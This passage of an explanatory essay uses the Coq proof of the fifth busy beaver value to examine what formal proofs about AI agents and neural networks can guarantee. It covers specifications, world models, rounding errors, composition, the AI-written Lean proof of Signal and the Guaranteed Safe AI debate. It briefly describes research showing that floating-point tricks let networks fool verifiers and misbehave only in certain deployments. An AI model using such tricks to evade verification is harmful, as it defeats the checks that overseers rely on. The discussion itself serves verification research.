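The theorem and its definitions are in a single file of 121 lines, including comments. Blanchard and colleagues say reading it takes no expertise in Coq.

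Small mistakes in such a file matter. If the definition of running time left out the failed attempt at the end of a run, the correct value would be 47,176,869. A worse mistake could define halting so that no machine ever halts. Coq would then accept a proof that every machine that halts does so within 100 steps, because there would be no halting machine to contradict it.

The S(5) theorem has some protection against this kind of mistake because it gives an exact value. The proof has to show that the 1989 champion halts after 47,176,870 steps, which it couldn't do if the definitions ruled out halting. A theorem that something never happens lacks this protection, because definitions that accidentally make the event impossible only make the theorem easier to prove.

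After the check, Coq prints the axioms that the proof uses, which are statements it assumes without proof. The only one is functional extensionality, under which two functions are equal if they give the same result for every input. For example, doubling a number and adding it to itself are the same function. This is convenient for Turing machines, because a tape is a function from cell numbers to symbols. The axiom is widely accepted, and Blanchard and colleagues note that the proof could do without it but would be more complicated.

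The list of axioms is important because an axiom can hide a gap in the proof. Someone stuck on Skelet #17 could have added "Skelet #17 never halts" as an axiom and finished the rest of the proof. Coq would have accepted the result, but the axiom would have appeared on the list.

### Trusting the proof assistant

In Coq, a part called the kernel makes the final check of each proof. The rest of the software helps people write proofs, and a bug there can't by itself make the kernel accept a wrong one. *Requirements on the use of Coq in the context of Common Criteria*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, makes the same distinction for people who evaluate security products. Evaluators have to trust the kernel, but they check whether the developers followed the rules for writing proofs.

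The 45-minute version of *Coq-BB5* also relies on the compiler that turns Coq programs into machine code. A reader who doesn't want to trust that compiler can run an earlier version, which takes longer.

Two Coq experts, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, reviewed mxdys's proof. They agreed that the formal statement matches the claim about the fifth busy beaver value, that the proof compiles without problems, and that it uses only the one standard axiom. Blanchard and colleagues add that experts ruled out that the proof exploits a bug in Coq. Forster and Zimmermann were outsiders to the proof, but they later co-authored the paper. The collaboration also describes its review system as "extremely minimal". Still, the formal statement is short enough that any other Coq user can check that it matches the claim.

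The Lean translation of July 2026 is a further check. If a bug in Coq's kernel had let a false step through, Lean would probably have rejected that step, since the two programs have separate kernels. Lean also has several independent kernels, written in different programming languages, and Lean (2026) runs a site where anyone can submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug.

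### Claims that readers couldn't check

Earlier researchers gave their readers much less evidence. Brady settled the last 218 four-state machines by studying "voluminous printouts" of their runs, which showed "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop.

Georgi Georgiev's 2003 program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. It reportedly settled every five-state machine except 43. It also settled every four-state machine and gave the same four-state value as Brady's proof, which is good evidence that most of it worked. But a bug that affected only five-state machines wouldn't have shown up in that comparison.

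In 2008, Joachim Hertel described another method, which left 1,000 machines unsettled, and reported proving by hand that 900 of them never halt. Blanchard and colleagues know of no published copy of Hertel's program or of the 900 proofs. Even if the proofs were published, checking them at an hour each would take one person more than 22 working weeks.

These claims may all have been largely correct, but the collaboration had to reconstruct Georgiev's method before anyone could rely on it.

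Some five-state results still have weaker support than S(5). Contributors used Coq to translate the programs in the proof into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and added commands that print each machine and whether it halts. They used this list to calculate that Σ(5) is 4,098 and that no halting machine visits more than 12,289 cells. Coq hasn't checked the added commands or the programs that did the counting, although three reproductions gave the same results. An error is unlikely, because the halting machines are easy to run. But anyone who uses the cell limit to conclude that a machine never halts is relying on this unchecked code as well as on Coq.

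### Specifying what an agent must not do

A proof about an agent needs the same inspection. The specification is often the first problem, because "causes no harm" lacks the exact meaning for a household robot that "never halts" has for a Turing machine.

Some ordinary software has specifications that are nearly as precise. De Moura, who started the Lean project, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. The theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte gives back the original, at every compression level.

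This theorem is exact, but it doesn't require the program to make files smaller. A program that left every file unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. Someone has to notice this omission and check separately that files shrink.

A robot's developer can replace "no harm" with a condition that a program can test, such as "the arm never moves faster than 25 centimetres a second when a person is within a metre". The condition rules out some injuries, but the arm could still drop a hot pan. The developer can add a rule about pans, and then others, but each rule gives reviewers more to read and can contain mistakes. No proof can show that the list includes every harm, because that would require an exact definition of harm, which the developer doesn't have.

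### Modelling the environment

The theorem about S(5) covers the machines' entire environment, which is just a blank tape, whereas a model of a road has to leave out nearly everything about the real road.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second, and its controller starts to brake when an obstacle is 40 metres away. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration.

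| Road | Slowing, in metres per second squared | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 | 33 metres |
| Wet | 4 | 50 metres |
| Icy | 1 | 200 metres |

If the model assumes the brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s², a proof that the car always stops in time is correct, but it doesn't apply to a wet road, where braking is weaker. The developer can lower the assumed minimum to 4 m/s² and make the controller brake earlier. Covering ice this way too would require keeping 200 metres clear ahead at all times, which is impractical in a city.

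A better controller could measure the road's grip and slow down when the grip falls below the assumed value. The developer would then have to prove something about the sensor too, or at least test how often it is wrong. This shifts part of the uncertainty to the sensor, where people can measure it, but doesn't remove it.

### Rounding errors

Neural networks usually round numbers as they compute, which Turing machines don't do. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 16,777,217 exactly, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216. With exact arithmetic, y equals x for every x between 0.5 and 1, so it is easy to prove that y is at least 0.5 for these inputs. But on a computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, y is 0 for all of them.

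Real networks rarely contain such large numbers, but Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that smaller errors can also invalidate a proof. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verification program could only just prove that no small change to its pixels would alter the network's answer. They then found a small change that altered the answer. They also built networks that caused a different kind of verification program to give wrong results.

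One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval is sure to contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) pointed out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this may not be enough, because the deployed network's own answer is rounded and may lie outside the interval.

The rounded answer can depend on the order of addition. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and behave badly only in a particular deployment environment. Every verification program they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

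Networks that use only whole numbers avoid the rounding problem, as long as no number grows too large for its storage. Another option is to prove the property for the arithmetic that the deployed network uses, including the order of operations. Coq, now called Rocq, has built-in operations for 64-bit rounded numbers, but its manual lists their properties as axioms that users have to trust. Its fast modes of computation also assume that the processor follows the usual standard for rounding. These assumptions are reasonable, but the proof of S(5) didn't need any of them.

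### Combining verified parts

Two agents with correct proofs can still collide. Suppose each of two delivery robots checks that a junction is empty before entering it. Each has a proof that it never enters an occupied junction, provided that nothing changes between the check and the move. If both robots check at the same moment, both see an empty junction and both enter, each breaking the assumption in the other's proof.

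To combine the proofs, the developer has to show that each part satisfies the assumptions of the others. For the robots, that could mean adding a lock that only one can hold at a time, and proving that the lock works.

The same issue arises between a program and the computer that runs it. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* explains that people usually prove properties of source code, which an ordinary compiler then translates for the machine. The proof doesn't directly cover the translated program, the operating system or the code that connects the verified part to the rest of the application.

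Some projects extend the proof below the source code. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, extended theirs to the binary code that the processor executes, so they don't have to assume that the compiler translated the source correctly.

### The proof for Signal

The largest recent example of a verified component is part of Signal, a system for sending private messages. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the result on 10 November. In the technical paper, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. (The announcement's one-line summary says "over three million".)

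The proofs cover the handshake, in which two devices agree on a first secret key, and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. The main properties are:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker can't learn the key that the two devices agree on.
- Authentication: an attacker can't pass off a message as someone else's.
- Forward secrecy: stealing a key doesn't reveal earlier messages.
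- Post-compromise security: after a temporary break-in, later messages become private again.

These properties are much easier to define than the absence of harm, but each definition must specify what the attacker can do. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes two kinds of proof. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers and rely on assumptions about the strength of the basic cryptographic operations. A symbolic proof, which assumes those operations are unbreakable, shows that the handshake stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer.

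The researchers built a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's own library, and compiled it for 64-bit ARM processors. The theorems are about the resulting machine code. As with seL4, readers therefore have to trust a formal description of what each processor instruction does, but not the compiler.

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab, 2026) lists what the proof leaves out:

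| Inside the proof | Outside it |
|---|---|
| One-to-one sessions and messages | Group chats and use across several devices |
| A test program for ARM Linux | The Android and iOS apps |
| What the instructions compute | Leaks through timing or power use |
| How the protocol uses its keys | How the keys are generated |
| How the protocol combines basic cryptographic operations | Whether those operations are themselves secure |

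The proof excludes key generation. If a faulty phone gave everyone the same key, the theorems would still be true, but an attacker could read every message. The proof also excludes the mobile apps, which is less worrying because the researchers expect the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. WhatsApp also uses the Signal protocol, but the proof doesn't cover its software.

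A commenter on *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) asked who would read six million lines of Lean. Nobody has to, because Lean checks the proofs. But people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which is about 215 times as long as the file for S(5).

According to DeepMind's account, which Schneier quotes, human experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then audited the proof and picked out about one per cent of the codebase for a second look. Relying on Lean to check the rest of the proof steps is sound. But if the experts misread a definition and the agents didn't flag it, Lean could not detect the mistake.

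The researchers also reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago. In each case, the system proved that the buggy program violated one of the security theorems. This test serves the same purpose as the champion in the proof of S(5), because it shows that the definitions allow the bad event. Catching two known bugs doesn't show that the specifications would expose every other kind.

The whole project took four weeks, which is very fast for a proof at this level. But an agent that sends its messages through the verified code could still send a private file, well encrypted, to the wrong person.

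### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for providing similar guarantees for AI systems in general. The framework needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit.

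Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that:

- proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, but only approximate ones about the physical world;
- the most serious threats, such as engineered pandemics, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model well enough;
- even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to predict the outcome;
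- AI is unlikely to remove these obstacles soon;
- anyone can check a mathematical proof on a computer, but checking that a physical machine matches its description takes repeated inspections.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the programme's guarantees depend on stated assumptions, which people can examine and improve, and don't provide certainty about the world. She adds that a model can allow for uncertainty without predicting every detail, and that the approach could start with narrow applications where good models exist.

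This is a fair answer for a lift or a power station, where engineers already work with models and safety margins. It is weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. A model that covered everything those people might do with the assistant's answers would probably permit almost any outcome, so no useful assistant could meet the specification.

Evidence since 2024 has weakened one part of Dickson's case. AI systems now write very large proofs, and de Moura argues that the barrier to verified software "is no longer AI capability". De Moura and Tegmark, another of the framework's authors, have both presented plans for Signal Shot, a separate effort to verify Signal in stages. It would translate the source code into Lean, so that part of the proof would not cover the compiler. Chaudhuri, who led the DeepMind paper, is more cautious and told Wired that there is "a long distance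 to go" before the method can cover all the world's software. Dickson's main objections still stand, because making proofs easier to write doesn't make a model of a pandemic more accurate.

The busy beaver proof helps show that people can trust a proof too long for anyone to read, if its statement is short and an independent program checks the rest. It also shows that an exhaustive argument about millions of programs can cover every case, even when some programs behave in ways nobody expected.

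The busy beaver proof has no bearing on Dickson's objections about the physical world, because a Turing machine is identical to its description, its starting tape is known exactly, and nothing outside can interfere with it. A developer can confirm that an agent runs the verified software by comparing the files, but this doesn't show that the agent's sensors work or that its surroundings match the model.

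Better world models also wouldn't guarantee that people can find a proof. Researchers have a perfect model of Antihydra, a six-state machine, and an exact specification, but nobody has found a proof. Supporters of guaranteed safety therefore need systems designed so that a proof exists and people can find it. The proof of S(5) doesn't show how to design such systems, because its machines came from a list and weren't designed to be easy to verify.

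### Questions to ask about a verified agent

When a developer says that an agent has been verified, a reader can ask:

1. Which version does the proof cover, and is it the source code, the network's weights or the program that actually runs?
2. What exactly does the theorem state, and how many lines of definitions does a person have to read to understand it?
3. Does the proof fail for a version that is known to be unsafe?
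4. Which axioms and other unproved assumptions does it use?
5. Which starting situations and inputs does it include, and does it cover one decision, a limited run or an unlimited one?
6. What does the model of the environment leave out, and what does the agent do when its surroundings no longer fit the model?
7. Does the proof use the same arithmetic as the deployed hardware, including rounding and the order of operations?
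8. Has anyone shown that the other parts of the system satisfy the assumptions made about them?
9. How many cases timed out or came back UNKNOWN, and how does the agent handle them?
10. Can someone outside the project rerun the check, preferably with a different proof checker?
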